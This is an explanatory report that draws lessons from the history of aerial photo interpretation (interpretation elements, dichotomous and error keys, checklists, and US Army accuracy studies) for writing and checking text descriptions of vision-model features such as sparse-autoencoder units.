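# What aerial photo interpretation teaches about checkable descriptions of vision-model features

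## What are photo interpretation, model features and checkable descriptions?

Photo interpretation is the examination of images, usually taken from the air or from space, to identify objects and judge their significance. The definition dates back at least to 1952, when it appeared in *Report of Commission VII (Photographic Interpretation) to the International Society of Photogrammetry*, by Colwell, Bradshaw and colleagues. Foresters, geologists, archaeologists and armies all use photo interpretation. Photogrammetry is the related practice of taking exact measurements from photographs. Interpreters also measure things, but their main product is a judgment in words, such as "this is a cedar swamp" or "this is an airfield".

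Researchers who study vision models, the neural networks that process images, now do something that looks similar. They collect pictures that activate a small part of a network and write down what the pictures have in common, or have another AI system write it. These short texts are called feature descriptions. People who oversee AI systems would like to rely on them, so they need a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

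### Reading an aerial photograph

Interpreters break their judgements down into a small set of visual signs, called the elements of interpretation. Natural Resources Canada's *Elements of Visual Interpretation* lists seven, while Olson's *Elements of Photographic Interpretation Common to Several Sensors* listed nine in 1960. For *Cognitive Themes Emerging from Air Photo Interpretation Texts Published to 1960*, Bianchetti and MacEachren (2015) searched 16 old textbooks and manuals for mentions of eleven elements. Fifteen of the texts discussed the elements, and tone came up most often. This report uses eight: tone, texture, shape, size, shadow, pattern, site and association.

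One of Olson's photographs shows the University of Illinois power plant, with two tall smokestacks, a large building, coal piles, conveyors and cooling towers. Olson used it to illustrate only association, but all eight elements would apply to a similar plant photographed from directly overhead, with a river and a railway beside it.

Tone is relative brightness or colour. The coal shows up as dark patches on paler ground. All the other elements depend on tone, because without differences in brightness no outlines would be visible. Texture is how tone varies over a small area, so a paved yard looks smooth and the wood next to it looks rough. According to University of Twente's *Interpretation elements*, a single pixel has a tone, only a group of neighbouring pixels has a texture, and the remaining elements belong to whole objects or combinations of them.

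Shape is the outline of an object. Straight edges usually mean human work. The lecture notes in UC Santa Barbara's *Elements, Aids, Techniques, Methods & Procedures of Airphoto Interpretation* include the rule that a road can turn at a right angle but a railway cannot, so the line that bends gently towards the coal is probably the railway. Size matters in both absolute and relative terms, and here the main building is far bigger than the houses nearby. Shadows show profiles that are hard to see from overhead. A smokestack looks like little more than a dot from above, but its shadow shows its full profile on the ground. Shadows also hide whatever lies under them. Pattern is regular arrangement, such as cooling towers in an even row or trees in an orchard.

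Site is an object's position in the terrain. Power plants, for example, are often on river banks. Association is the presence of other, related objects nearby. A smokestack alone could belong to a brickworks, and a heap of coal could belong to a rail yard, but when stacks, coal, conveyors and cooling towers appear together, a coal-fired power plant is by far the best explanation.

Olson used Colwell's phrase "convergence of evidence" for this way of reasoning. An interpreter can identify some objects from one clue, such as the Pentagon from its shape, but needs tone, shape and association together to identify the dam in Natural Resources Canada's practice photograph. Conclusions drawn from combined clues are probable rather than certain. According to the UC Santa Barbara notes, interpreters mostly label objects "likely", "possible" or "probable" and very rarely express more certainty.

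The elements give interpreters a common vocabulary for giving reasons. Interpreters later used this vocabulary to build their keys, which are reference collections of example images and recognition signs. The elements are not an account of how an expert thinks. Olson allowed that interpreters may weigh them unconsciously, and the University of Twente says their use is often intuitive, so an expert can be right without being able to explain why.

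### Features, and why some are hard to name

A vision model turns an image into numbers through a series of stages, the last of which produces its output. A feature is a single number that the model computes for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" and includes the output of one neuron, a weighted combination of several neurons, and one unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). The activation is the feature's value on a given image or part of an image. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the model and record the activation on each one. They then usually give the images with the highest activations to a model that handles both pictures and text, which writes the description. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes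 this routine before proposing an alternative.

The task looks easy if every one of those images shows a dog's snout, but often they have no such common theme. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* explains, nobody has found anything common to cats and cars that would account for this. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

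The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. This is plausible, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every concept. In a toy model with two neurons and two concepts, "cat" might raise both neurons, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second. The two patterns are fully distinct and each concept could have its own neuron, yet the first neuron responds to both cats and cars.

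Whatever the cause, no short phrase will fit a neuron of that kind well. Researchers have therefore looked for better things to describe than neurons, and the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known attempt. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active features out of a large set. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe its two halves. An encoder takes the internal state, a list of numbers *e*, and computes a much longer list of activations *z*, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

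*e* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and each *z* is how strongly that direction is present in the image. (The formula omits a constant term for simplicity.) Training pushes the SAE to rebuild *e* accurately while using few directions for any one input. The hope is that "cat" and "front of a car" will become separate features, each of which a short text can describe.

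Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards the SAE only for accurate reconstruction with few active features, not for matching human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several scores that researchers use as signs of an interpretable SAE. The established scores did not agree with one another or with a new score that the team had checked in a user study. So a feature from an SAE may be easier to describe than a neuron, but we can't assume that a good description exists.

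### What makes a description checkable

In both fields, an expert or a machine describes images in words, and someone who did not examine the images must decide whether to rely on the description. In *Survey of Psychological Factors in Image Interpretation*, a planning study for the US Army, Zeidner and Birnbaum (1959) described the interpreter's task as getting information to "action people". They wanted the information to be accurate and complete because they thought a failure in either respect could lead to military failure.

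People who act on descriptions of images can seldom look at the images for themselves, because there are too many. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, recounts that the first successful American photo-satellite mission, in August 1960, covered more of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Someone overseeing a vision model has a similar problem, because one SAE can have many thousands of features and no one is going to study the top images for every one.

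In 1959, after reviewing 68 publications and contacting 19 organisations, Zeidner and Birnbaum still listed an objective measure of interpreter performance as something to be developed. Seven years earlier, Colwell and colleagues had more or less recommended trusting the profession, calling its methods precise and its results reliable. The evaluation of feature descriptions is hardly any better. Oikarinen and colleagues brought together the methods of 19 studies and found that they used a wide variety of scores, often without justifying the choice.

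It seems wiser to ask for descriptions that a sceptic could test. Call a description checkable if it meets three conditions:

1. Another party can apply the words to new images.
2. Someone can score the result against something independent of the describer.
3. A record shows how the describer reached the judgement.

The first condition rules out vagueness. Two strangers given a new set of photographs would mostly agree on which ones show a coal-fired power plant, but much less on which ones show "a site of industrial character". Similarly, "dog snouts seen from the front" is a better feature description than "friendly scenes", even before anyone knows whether either is true.

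The independent evidence used to check a description differs between the two fields. For photographs, this evidence, called reference data, might come from a field visit. The UC Santa Barbara notes distinguish visits before the interpretation, which teach the interpreter what the object looks like, from visits afterwards, which verify the result. Fieldwork can cost about three times as much as laboratory work. For a feature, the reference data are the activations themselves, which a computer can easily produce for any number of images. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the images used to test a description must not be the ones used to write it. A person or another model must still judge whether each image fits the description, because the activations don't settle that.

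Suppose the power plant turns out to be a cement works. If the interpreter recorded "stacks from shadow, coal from tone, railway from curvature", a reviewer can find which sign led to the mistake. For a feature, the equivalent record would list the images the describer saw, their activations and the instructions the describer received. Without such a record, a reviewer may still catch the mistake, but will have trouble explaining it or preventing the next one.

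A checkable description can of course be false. Its advantage is that somebody other than the describer can find that out.

### False claims and omissions

A photo interpreter can report a power plant where there is none or miss one that is there. Describing a model feature carries the same two risks, because it amounts to claiming that the feature is active on images that fit the description and inactive on the rest. The feature may be inactive on an image that fits or active on one that doesn't.

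| | Object is there, or feature is active | Object is absent, or feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpreter names the object, or image fits the description** | Correct claim | False claim |
| **Interpreter does not name it, or image does not fit** | Omission | Correct rejection |

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example of both errors. Their probing dataset consists of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on only the first three, so "pet" describes it perfectly. The description "dog" makes no false claims but omits the cat. "Animal" covers all three active images, but it also makes false claims about the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A judge who saw only the images on which the neuron is active would miss these three errors.

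A count of missed targets or of false alarms is therefore of little use without the other. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) reports both for the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network that engineers at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory were testing on simplified shapes from aerial photographs. In a preliminary test, they trained it to pick out the letter X from nine other letters. It detected all ten X's but also gave the "target" response to 59% of the other letters, so only ten of its 63 "target" responses were correct. On a harder task, finding a ship's outline against a cluttered background, it detected 83% of the ships and gave false alarms on 12% of the backgrounds without a ship.

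Whether false claims or omissions do more harm depends on the use. Murray thought that detection might sometimes matter enough to justify many false alarms. Zeidner and Birnbaum, however, suspected that interpreters, whose training stressed accuracy, left out things they had seen but were unsure of. If so, the interpreters were making fewer false claims but more omissions. This was only a hypothesis for the Army to test, but a cautious describer of model features might do the same.

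### The comparison is an analogy

If a practice made aerial photo interpreters more accurate, that is a reason to try it on descriptions of model features. It is not evidence that the practice will work there, because photographs and model features are different things.

Searches of the web, preprints and discussion forums up to December 2026 found no work that compares photo interpretation with feature descriptions, although such searches can easily miss something.

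The two fields are linked historically. O'Connor found in declassified documents that the CIA's photo interpretation centre worked on the Perceptron from 1963 to 1966, hoping that a machine could take over some of the scanning of dull or repetitive film. Irwin's *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (2024) is a second history of the agency's work on automatic target recognition. The researchers on these projects wanted a network to do the interpreters' looking for them, which is a different problem from describing what the parts of a network respond to.

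The most similar method comes from neuroscience. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a language model to describe what visual neurons in monkeys respond to, under fixed headings that include spatial arrangement, colour and contrast, and changes that don't affect the response. Most of these headings would have been familiar to a photo interpreter of Olson's generation. The researchers told the model to prefer concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight", to terms like "an eye".

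## How were interpretation keys and checklists built?

Interpretation keys, reference collections of example images and recognition signs, were popular largely because training was short. According to the *Report of Commission VII*, a student might have a few weeks to learn to recognise almost every natural and man-made feature of the Earth's surface, and no instructor knew them all. A key let someone who knew cement works or mangrove swamps pass that knowledge on to people who had never seen them.

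### From wartime handbooks to a formal definition

Interpreters had reference material of this kind before they called it a key. Bigelow (1963), in *Photographic Interpretation Keys*, counted one or two US Army studies from the First World War as keys, along with many references from the Second, including one on Japanese anti-aircraft positions that he had helped prepare in 1943. The people who made these keys were in a hurry, and the keys varied widely in form and content.

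The word "key" came from the classification of plants, animals and rocks. A botanist's key is a table of characteristics arranged so that the reader can work out a plant's name. Bigelow found little use of the word among photo interpreters before 1946. One of his earliest examples was by Robert Colwell, head of training at the US Naval Photographic Intelligence Center. In *The Estimation of Ground Conditions from Aerial Photographic Interpretation of Vegetation Types* (1946), Colwell wanted to tell commanders what the ground was like in places their troops had not reached. Plants are a good guide to ground conditions. In the tropical Pacific, casuarina trees grow on firm sandy beaches where vehicles can land, while nipa palms grow in brackish swamps that are very hard to cross. Colwell had devised his key during the war to teach student officers to tell such plants apart.

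After the war, American universities made keys to beaches, glacial landforms, farm crops and Antarctic terrain. The Korean War brought attention back to military targets, and the US Air Force began producing keys on a large scale in about 1952. By 1963 there were more than two hundred keys, not counting interpreters' private files.

A committee of the US armed services drew up standard definitions, which the *Report of Commission VII* published in 1952 with a request for comments. Under these definitions, a key ideally combines annotated example photographs with a systematic description, in words or graphics, of each object's recognition features. The photographs include stereograms, which are pairs of overlapping photographs that show a scene in three dimensions. The committee presumably wanted both parts because a beginner can't tell from a photograph of a cement works which features matter,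 and a phrase such as "rounded crown" could mean several things to someone who has never seen the tree.

### Selective and elimination keys

The committee also classified keys by how the user reaches an answer. With a selective key, the user looks through the examples and picks the one that matches. An elimination key has the user follow set steps that rule out every object but one.

Selective keys ranged from an interpreter's own file of photographs and notes to essays with a few illustrations. The most developed form, the integrated-selective key, placed photographs of each object next to a description of the features used to recognize it, much as a field guide to birds does.

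Elimination keys came in three forms. A dichotomous key was a series of paired, contrasting descriptions, and the user chose one from each pair. A disc key presented the choices on rotating wheels. The *Report of Commission VII* shows part of one for tropical vegetation. The user first chose one of two pointers, depending on whether the ground was well drained or poorly drained, then turned it to the matching set of features on the outer wheel and read the name of the vegetation through a window. A punch-card key had a base card listing all the types, and the user laid cards for the observed features over it until only one name still showed.

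Colwell and his co-authors thought the choice between these forms should depend on the number of classes and how much each class varied. Their example of an easy subject was the world's airships. There were few classes, and sister ships looked alike because their builders had used the same blueprints, so a disc or punch-card key would work well. Landforms were a hard subject because there are many kinds, erosion alters every example, and vegetation may hide the important features. An elimination key that covered all landforms might be impossible to make, and interpreters might have to fall back on selective keys.

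The wild vegetation of a region was an intermediate case, because it had many classes but not countless ones, and heredity keeps the members of a species fairly similar. The report recommended elimination keys for teaching it, with integrated-selective keys as a supplement, and cited tests on students. Discs and punch cards had too little room for full descriptions, so the dichotomous form was favoured.

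The committee preferred elimination keys wherever they were possible. But an elimination key depends on its wording, and the committee itself complained in its report that readers took terms such as "mottled texture" and "steep slope" in different ways. It proposed standard scales to fix their meaning, such as a printed scale of grays for tone. Three years later, Simontacchi, Choate and Bernstein (1955), in *Considerations in the Preparation of Keys to Natural Vegetation*, wrote that they had yet to see a vegetation key that used the scales. They thought that when a key had no scales or measurements, selective keys usually worked better than elimination keys, because two people who can't agree on what "medium gray" means are better off comparing pictures.

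### Working through a dichotomous key

The table below shortens Colwell's 1946 key to five pairs of choices. The user starts at pair 1 and follows the right-hand column.

| Choice | What the photograph shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Leaves are palm fronds | Go to 2 |
| 1b | Leaves are not palm fronds | Go to 4 |
| 2a | Scattered trees up to 100 feet tall, on well-drained ground | Coconut |
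| 2b | Trees under 30 feet, in nearly pure stands, on swampy ground | Go to 3 |
| 3a | Light tone, even height of about 10 feet, near the coast | Nipa palm |
| 3b | Dark tone, leaves in clear rosettes, uneven height | Sago palm |
| 4a | Swampy ground that often floods | Go to 5 |
| 4b | Well-drained ground | Other grasses and forests |
| 5a | Grass of even grey tone and velvety texture, usually on stream banks | Wild cane |
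| 5b | Trees of varying tone and texture | Mangrove or swamp forest |

Colwell identified some light-toned plants beside a river on Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands, step by step. Single fronds hung over the water and cast shadows on it, so the plants were palms (1a). Judging by the shadows and the stereoscopic view, they were about a tenth as tall as the casuarinas on the beach. They had to be under 30 feet, or the casuarinas would have been taller than any known to exist (2b). The nearly pure stand and the swampy ground supported the same conclusion. Colwell then used the plants' light tone and even height to identify them as nipa palm (3a).

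Suppose a poor print hides the fronds and the user chooses 1b. The ground is swampy, so the user arrives at pair 5. Colwell expected a user who had taken a wrong branch to find out soon, because the later descriptions would not fit. Here 5b does not fit, since these plants are even in tone and height, but 5a fits rather well. Wild cane is also even in tone and grows along streams, and Colwell gave its usual height as 6 to 8 feet, not far from the nipa's 10. A hurried user could write down "wild cane" and never suspect a mistake. The remaining difference is texture, which Colwell called "velvety" for cane and "feathery" for nipa, and two people may apply those words differently.

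A user may also be unable to choose between branches. Colwell advised taking either one and going back if it turned out to be wrong. By 1952 the key opened with drainage, and the *Report of Commission VII* acknowledged that a user who couldn't tell swampy ground from dry might not know where to go next. With punch cards, the same user could skip drainage and use whatever features the photograph did show.

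The path through a dichotomous key can serve as a record. Someone who writes "1b, no fronds visible; 4a, standing water; 5a, velvety texture" gives a reviewer three separate claims to check. If a ground visit then finds nipa palms, the reviewer can return to the photograph and trace the error to pair 1. If many users go wrong at pair 1, the wording or the printing is probably at fault. Colwell designed the key for teaching, not for audits, so this use is inferred from how the key works. As evidence for the key, he reported that students with two or three hours of instruction averaged 80% accuracy with it, but he gave no figure for students without it.

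The recorded path may not show how the interpreter reached the answer, because someone experienced may recognise a nipa palm at a glance and fill in the path afterwards. A reviewer could still check the path.

Researchers have continued to use dichotomous keys. *Taxonomic identification of Amazonian tree crowns from aerial photography* presents web-based keys to ten groups of rainforest trees in Ecuador, with Google Earth as the main platform.

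### Direct and associative keys

Colwell's key is used to identify plants visible in the photograph, which makes it a direct key under the 1952 definitions. An associative key helps the user deduce something the photograph doesn't show directly, such as the soil under a forest.

Heath (1955), in *An Associative Method of Regional Photo Interpretation*, compared the two on a photograph of a wooded, hilly part of Wisconsin. An interpreter using direct keys would miss the main point but still find useful details: rounded glacial hills, a stand of hardwoods with scattered conifers, and what looked like a farm, with hay in the next field and a pit behind one of the houses.

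With an associative key, the interpreter would start from the same hills and read that hills of this type often contain gravel. The scattered pines were weak evidence of gravel, because pines tend to grow on coarse soils. Most of the other trees were young aspens, which in that region grow after pine is removed. The farm road had the regular curves of an old logging railway, which also suggested that loggers had taken pine from the hills. None of these clues was conclusive, but together they gave the interpreter a reason to look at the "farmhouse" again. The supposed barn turned out to have a rectangular tower where a farm would have a silo. The site was a cement block plant that used gravel from the pit.

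Heath was arguing for associative keys and picked an example that suited them, but he accepted that they demand more of the user. He wanted each entry to list the direct features first, so that people with little training could stop there and leave the associations to those who understood the geology and plant ecology. He objected to relying on direct keys alone because they can't include indications that are only "possible" or "probable". In the far north of the United States, spruce may indicate moist clay, pine a sandy ridge and larch a wet swamp, but not always. The maker of a direct key therefore has to group all three as "conifers", and the user learns almost nothing about the ground from that label.

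### Making a key

The makers of a key first decide what it will identify, where it will apply and who will use it. Simontacchi and colleagues used pines to show why the area matters. The eastern United States has at least ten commercial species of pine, while the forests around the Great Lakes have only three. A single key to all the eastern species would be hard to make and use.

Some keys specified how to take the photographs. *The Preparation of Photo-Interpretation Keys* (O'Neill, 1952) describes one for a company that made bobbins out of dogwood and wanted to know where the trees grew. It required photographs on ordinary black-and-white film at a scale of 1:40,000, taken while the dogwood was in bloom, just after the local apple orchards had finished. Under those conditions the dogwoods appeared as pure white dots that O'Neill said inexperienced people could find, but the key was useless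 at any other time of year.

*A Preferred Approach to the Military Photo Interpretation of Industries* (Bigelow, 1955) gives the fullest account of how to build a key, in this case for factories. The first step is to collect good photographs of every type of industry in the region, common or rare, including those of no military interest, because users need to be able to rule them out. In the discussion of the paper, John Roscoe, an Air Force specialist, recalled a wartime Navy class that had spent six weeks on the major industries. In the final examination, the students had to identify a tissue paper plant that stood on a river and looked important, and they gave all kinds of answers.

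Bigelow wanted the maker to verify the identity of every example. Where that was impossible, the caption should say "possible" or "probable". He was strict about this because he thought that one wrong identification of an important industry would tend to discredit the whole key. The maker then measured the examples, so that figures could replace phrases like "medium-sized storage tanks", and drew up a table showing which components each industry had. His comparison of a flour mill with a cement works would give a table like this:

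| Component | Flour mill | Cement works |
|---|---|---|
| Storage silos | Yes | Yes |
| Limestone and a quarry | No | Yes |
| Rotary kiln | No | Yes |
| Central building several times taller than any at the other plant | Probably | No |

The kiln and the limestone can separate the two, but silos can't, so a key that relied on silos would fail here. The key's maker turns the useful rows into pairs of choices, starting with broad groups such as chemical production and narrowing to single industries.

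This method works only where different industries look different from the air. Maynard (1955), in *Validity of PI Keys in the Interpretation of Industry*, called a blast furnace a "triple-threat" image because it reveals the raw material, the process and the product. Most recognisable equipment, such as tanks and chimneys, reveals only a process or function. Light assembly plants are even harder to identify. Bigelow remarked that some old textile mills in New England might by then have been making anything from collar buttons to shoe horns, and that often the only way to find out was to read the sign outside. He advised key makers to group many light assembly plants as "miscellaneous", which gives a less specific answer but avoids a false one.

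The remaining steps were writing, editing, a mock-up of the pages, an evaluation, the final layout, printing and distribution. The process was slow. Interest in keys peaked around 1955, but the Air Force produced more of them in 1959 than in any other year.

### Checklists and report sheets

A key can help prevent false claims, but it does little about objects the interpreter never noticed. Checklists dealt with that problem by specifying what to search for and in what order.

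Stone (1956), in *Air Photo Interpretation Procedures*, complained that the literature covered recognising objects at length but gave very little guidance on how to go about interpreting a photograph. Because beginners got lost in detail, he told them to study one topic at a time, in this order: transport, drainage, the shape of the land, natural vegetation, agriculture, other rural uses, towns, and finally specialised topics such as military features. The order began with things that most people recognise easily, and each topic helped with later ones. Rivers, for instance, help explain the shape of the land, and both help explain the vegetation.

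Within each topic, Stone listed steps for small-scale, medium-scale and large-scale photographs. For heavy industry, for example, the interpreter first outlined the transport lines in the industrial area and divided the area into separate factories. On more detailed photographs, the interpreter followed the major lines into each factory to find the raw materials and the power supply, then out again to find the finished products. This showed the general direction of the work through the plant. The interpreter waited until the most detailed photographs to try to name the materials, the products and the purpose of each building.

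For anything still unidentified, Stone had the interpreter keep asking "what else could it be?" until the answer was certain or the list of possibilities was as short as it could get. This guarded against settling on the first plausible answer, which is how the nipa palm was misidentified as wild cane in the earlier example.

Other checklists gave the components that identify an industry. Chisnell and Cole published a key to industrial components in 1958, and Bigelow cited them among the writers who thought that people with relatively little knowledge of a subject could use a logically organised key. *Mechanical Processing Industries*, a page from an Army training course, covers plants that crush, sort or otherwise change the physical form of raw materials. The signs include large stores of bulk material and waste, heavy use of power, and large, complex buildings, but also few pipelines,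 closed tanks or chimneys, and little fuel. Interpreters working from memory can easily forget to check for absences, but with a written list they have to check.

Standard sheets similarly guided what analysts wrote down. Rinker and Corl (1984), in *Air Photo Analysis, Photo Interpretation Logic, and Feature Extraction*, supplied Army terrain analysts with sets of these, including sheets for indicators, the logic of an interpretation and vegetation data. In their procedure, analysts examined the elements of the landscape in a fixed order, from landform and drainage to tone and texture, and worked on each pattern in three steps. They recognised the pattern and traced its boundary, then described its size, shape and spacing, and then stated what it signified about the ground. Rinker and Corl considered the last step the hardest. Keeping the description separate from the conclusion lets a reviewer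 accept that a gully is V-shaped but dispute what the analyst says about the soil.

### Complaints about keys

Some people doubted that keys were worth the effort. A 1957 survey found that 78% of the geology departments contacted did not use them in teaching. Stone suspected that the profession had already overemphasised them. He wrote that many keys required so much specialist knowledge that they were useful mainly to their inventors, and that a key made for one set of photographs might not suit another with a different scale, season or exposure.

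By 1963 interpretation keys had drawn enough criticism that Bigelow wrote a reply. He was hardly neutral, having spent four years on a US Forest Service project that produced keys for the Air Force. But he drew on a recent study of more than fifty military keys and admitted that some of them deserved the criticism.

One complaint was that keys were too bulky. In 1960 an Army colonel had remarked that moving a full set would require a truck and trailer. Bigelow answered that nobody needed the full set, since an interpreter in the field could manage with one regional key and some material on particular subjects. He added that most current keys were single volumes, and he expected automated systems to store the pages in miniature and retrieve them by code.

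Obsolescence was a more serious problem for keys to military subjects, though hardly for keys to landforms and vegetation. The keys to Japanese equipment became useless almost as soon as the war ended. Bigelow recommended ring binders, so that users could replace single pages, and later a central store whose staff would remove old items and add new photographs from the field. He also wanted keys to show the whole life of an installation. For an airfield, that would run from clearing the site through years of use and repair to abandonment and perhaps a return to farmland.

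Critics called keys badly organised and hard to use, and Bigelow partly agreed. Some were just picture books, and others lacked a proper glossary or index. The bindings also made it difficult to use a stereoscope, because an open book has a hump in the middle. Ring binders would fix this. For the other problems, he said makers should organise each key around its users' needs, as the better ones already did.

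The illustrations in many early keys were poor because printing destroyed fine detail. Some captions described details visible only in the original photograph, such as three soldiers getting into a van, so readers had to take the key maker's word for them. Bigelow replied that newer printing methods kept an estimated 95% or more of the detail. Photographic copies were better still but cost about ten times as much.

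The last complaint was that keys seldom gave a complete answer. Bigelow replied that they were never supposed to. He said they were for training students, introducing trained interpreters to new subjects and looking things up. He quoted Robert Frost, an engineer who had developed photo interpretation methods at Purdue University, as saying that a key helps to identify objects and analyse patterns but "does not interpret".

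Bigelow illustrated the difference with a driver who sees a rubber ball bounce into the street and brakes, expecting a child to follow. A key could help someone recognise the ball, but expecting the child takes knowledge that isn't in the picture. Similarly, an interpreter can follow a key correctly to "cement works" and still be wrong about whether the cement is for houses or bunkers. A reviewer who checks every step the interpreter took through the key won't find that mistake.

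## Did keys and checklists make interpreters more accurate?

In March 1955, when interest in keys was near its height, Young, a forestry teacher at the University of Maine, complained that nobody had measured what keys achieved. In *The Need for Quantitative Evaluation of the Photo Interpretation System*, he wrote that an interpreter with a key would probably report more information than one without, but asked whether anyone knew how much more, and how much of the extra information was correct.

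A listener objected that interpretation is too subjective to measure. Young replied that he wanted to score the report, not how the interpreter's mind worked. In his made-up example, an interpreter supplies 60% of the requested information without a key and 70% with one, so the key adds ten percentage points. This comparison addresses only his first question. It doesn't count false reports, and an interpreter who finds ten more real factories may also report twenty that don't exist.

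The evidence at the time was thin. Colwell's test of his vegetation key had no comparison group. In 1957 DeLancie and colleagues compared integrated-selective keys with dichotomous ones and reportedly found the two equally useful, especially for inexperienced interpreters. If so, the form of a key mattered less than the armed services committee had assumed when it recommended elimination keys.

### What the Army measured

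Most of the later tests came from a US Army research group that studied human factors in interpretation. Martinek and Sadacca (1961) described its methods in *Human Factors Studies in Image Interpretation*. The researchers used photographs from real reconnaissance missions, many from the Korean War. Experienced interpreters worked out the right answers using historical records and maps, and instructors at the Army's intelligence school checked the answers. Objects the experts couldn't agree on counted as neither right nor wrong.

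Most of the people tested were students about to graduate from the Army's interpretation course. The researchers put them into groups matched on course grades and aptitude tests, then changed one thing for one group. They scored accuracy (the share of reports that were right) and completeness (the share of real targets reported).

The first tests did not use keys, but they showed which errors a key would need to correct. In one, 109 new graduates had half an hour to find 14 vehicles in a North Korean convoy on good photographs. On average they made 8.4 correct identifications and 8.3 wrong ones. In another test, with 59 graduates, most of the wrong answers were features of no military significance reported as targets, which the Army researchers came to call "inventive" errors. Few came from mistaking one kind of target for another. An ordinary key can show what a tank looks like, but not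 which rocks and shadows could be mistaken for one.

### Keys to common mistakes

The U.S. Army Personnel Research Office's *Image Interpretation Task-Status Report, 30 June 1962* (1962) included a plan to analyse interpreters' mistakes and turn them into an "error" key. The Army called an ordinary key, which shows correctly identified objects, a "rights" key. Martinek and Sadacca (1965) tested the idea of an error key in *Error keys as reference aids in image interpretation*.

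Birnbaum, Sadacca and colleagues (1969) reported in *Summary of BESRL Surveillance Research* that error keys did better than rights keys, improving accuracy without reducing completeness. Completeness matters because interpreters can become more accurate by reporting only the obvious targets. The summary includes no figures and no comparison between using a rights key and using no key.

Powers, Brainard and colleagues (1973), in *Training Techniques for Rapid Target Detection*, gave figures for a training course based on an error key. To make the key, the Army's researchers had collected inventive errors from a range of images and asked expert interpreters to work out the probable cause of each. There were five main causes:

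- taking old vehicle tracks as a sign that vehicles were still there
- mistaking unusual shadows for targets
- seeing target-like features in unfamiliar objects
- confusing regular treetops with targets
- confusing rocks and other natural features with targets

Trainees first decided whether a marked object was a target, then read a short note on the mistake people commonly made about it and the probable reason. Afterwards, they practised with the key on 80 images containing about 200 marked objects.

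Eight Army interpreters, each with at least two years of field experience, searched matched sets of images before and after this training. Their false reports fell from more than two per image to about one. They still found about 43% of the real targets and took over 20% less time. A few interpreters with no field experience cut their false reports by 90%.

The eight had no comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. In the study's main experiment, nobody had an error key, yet the two groups that practised without a set search pattern also made fewer inventive errors afterwards. However, those groups also found fewer real targets, while the eight did not, so practice may not explain all of the eight's improvement.

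Another possibility is that the training simply taught people to say no. In the practice sessions, they judged about 95% of the non-targets correctly but only about 80% of the real targets. But their completeness didn't drop in the final test, as it should have if they had just become more cautious.

The Army also made an error key for Vietnam. Birnbaum and colleagues wrote that it considerably improved performance, and *Effectiveness of an error key for image interpretation in Vietnam* (Martinek, Hilligoss and Herrington, 1972) reports on it at length. All of these results agree, but they come from one research programme. Martinek and Sadacca developed the error key they tested, and Sadacca also co-wrote the 1973 study. A test by somebody with no stake in the idea would be much stronger evidence.

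### Rules for searching and reporting

Stone had told interpreters to work through a photograph in a fixed order, beginning with the transport lines. The main experiment by Powers and colleagues tested something similar. It divided 32 recent graduates into four groups of eight:

- The geometric group searched each image from left to right and top to bottom, like a page of print.
- The tactical group followed roads, rivers, trails and ridges, then checked places such as the ground around buildings.
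- The speeded group searched in any order but practised under time pressure.
- The control group searched in any order, with no pressure to speed up.

Before and after the training, everyone searched 32 images for up to two minutes each. They were instructed to mark only objects they were at least 90% sure were targets.

After training, the geometric and tactical groups found about one more real target per image than the other two groups, but also reported about four more false ones. The tactical group made the most false reports. Powers and colleagues suspected that people mistook puddles, oil stains and shadows on the roads for vehicles. Looking where targets were likely may also have made people readier to accept doubtful signs. The speeded group became nearly three times as fast without losing accuracy or completeness.

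Each group had only eight people, so these results are rough. The groups also differed before training, so the researchers adjusted the scores statistically. They suggested combining a search pattern with an error key, which might keep the extra targets and remove the false ones, but they did not test the combination.

The U.S. Army Personnel Research Office described three experiments in which interpreters given other rules, meant to make them look more closely, made no fewer errors than interpreters without the extra work. One rule required them to write down the main reason for each identification, another to give the length and width of every vehicle, and the third to name objects in finer detail, for example by saying what kind of trench they had found.

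The first of these results casts some doubt on the idea that recording reasons improves the judgement itself, though the record may still help reviewers trace mistakes.

Seeing their own mistakes seems to have helped interpreters more. In another experiment, three groups of 30 interpreted one set of photographs and then a second. Those who had marked their own first reports against the right answers made an average of 9.7 errors on the second set, compared with 16.6 for those told only their scores and 11.6 for those told nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct identifications or in overall accuracy. The clearest difference, between the first two groups, fits the idea behind the error key, that people learn more from specific mistakes than from a total. But interpreters who marked their own work made only slightly fewer errors than those told nothing.

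### Drawings, stereo pairs and a catalogue of image quality

The armed services committee had wanted stereo photographs in keys, but Army studies suggested that keys did not need them. According to Birnbaum and colleagues, schematic drawings appeared to work as well as photographs as reference material. This finding is tentative because the study behind it was still in preparation. A drawing can also show an object from several sides and at several scales, and it should reproduce better than a photograph in cheap printing.

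In one of the papers that Martinek and Sadacca introduced in 1961, Schwartz and Zeidner tested whether viewing photographs in three dimensions helped interpreters. They gave four sets of photographs to 59 graduates, half of whom received stereo pairs and half single photographs. The two groups did not differ significantly in right or wrong answers on any set. Young had asked for this kind of test, complaining that interpreters chose stereoscopes on the opinion of a few people who had tried them briefly. However, the test covered only finding and naming military targets, and stereo pairs remained useful for tasks such as measuring height.

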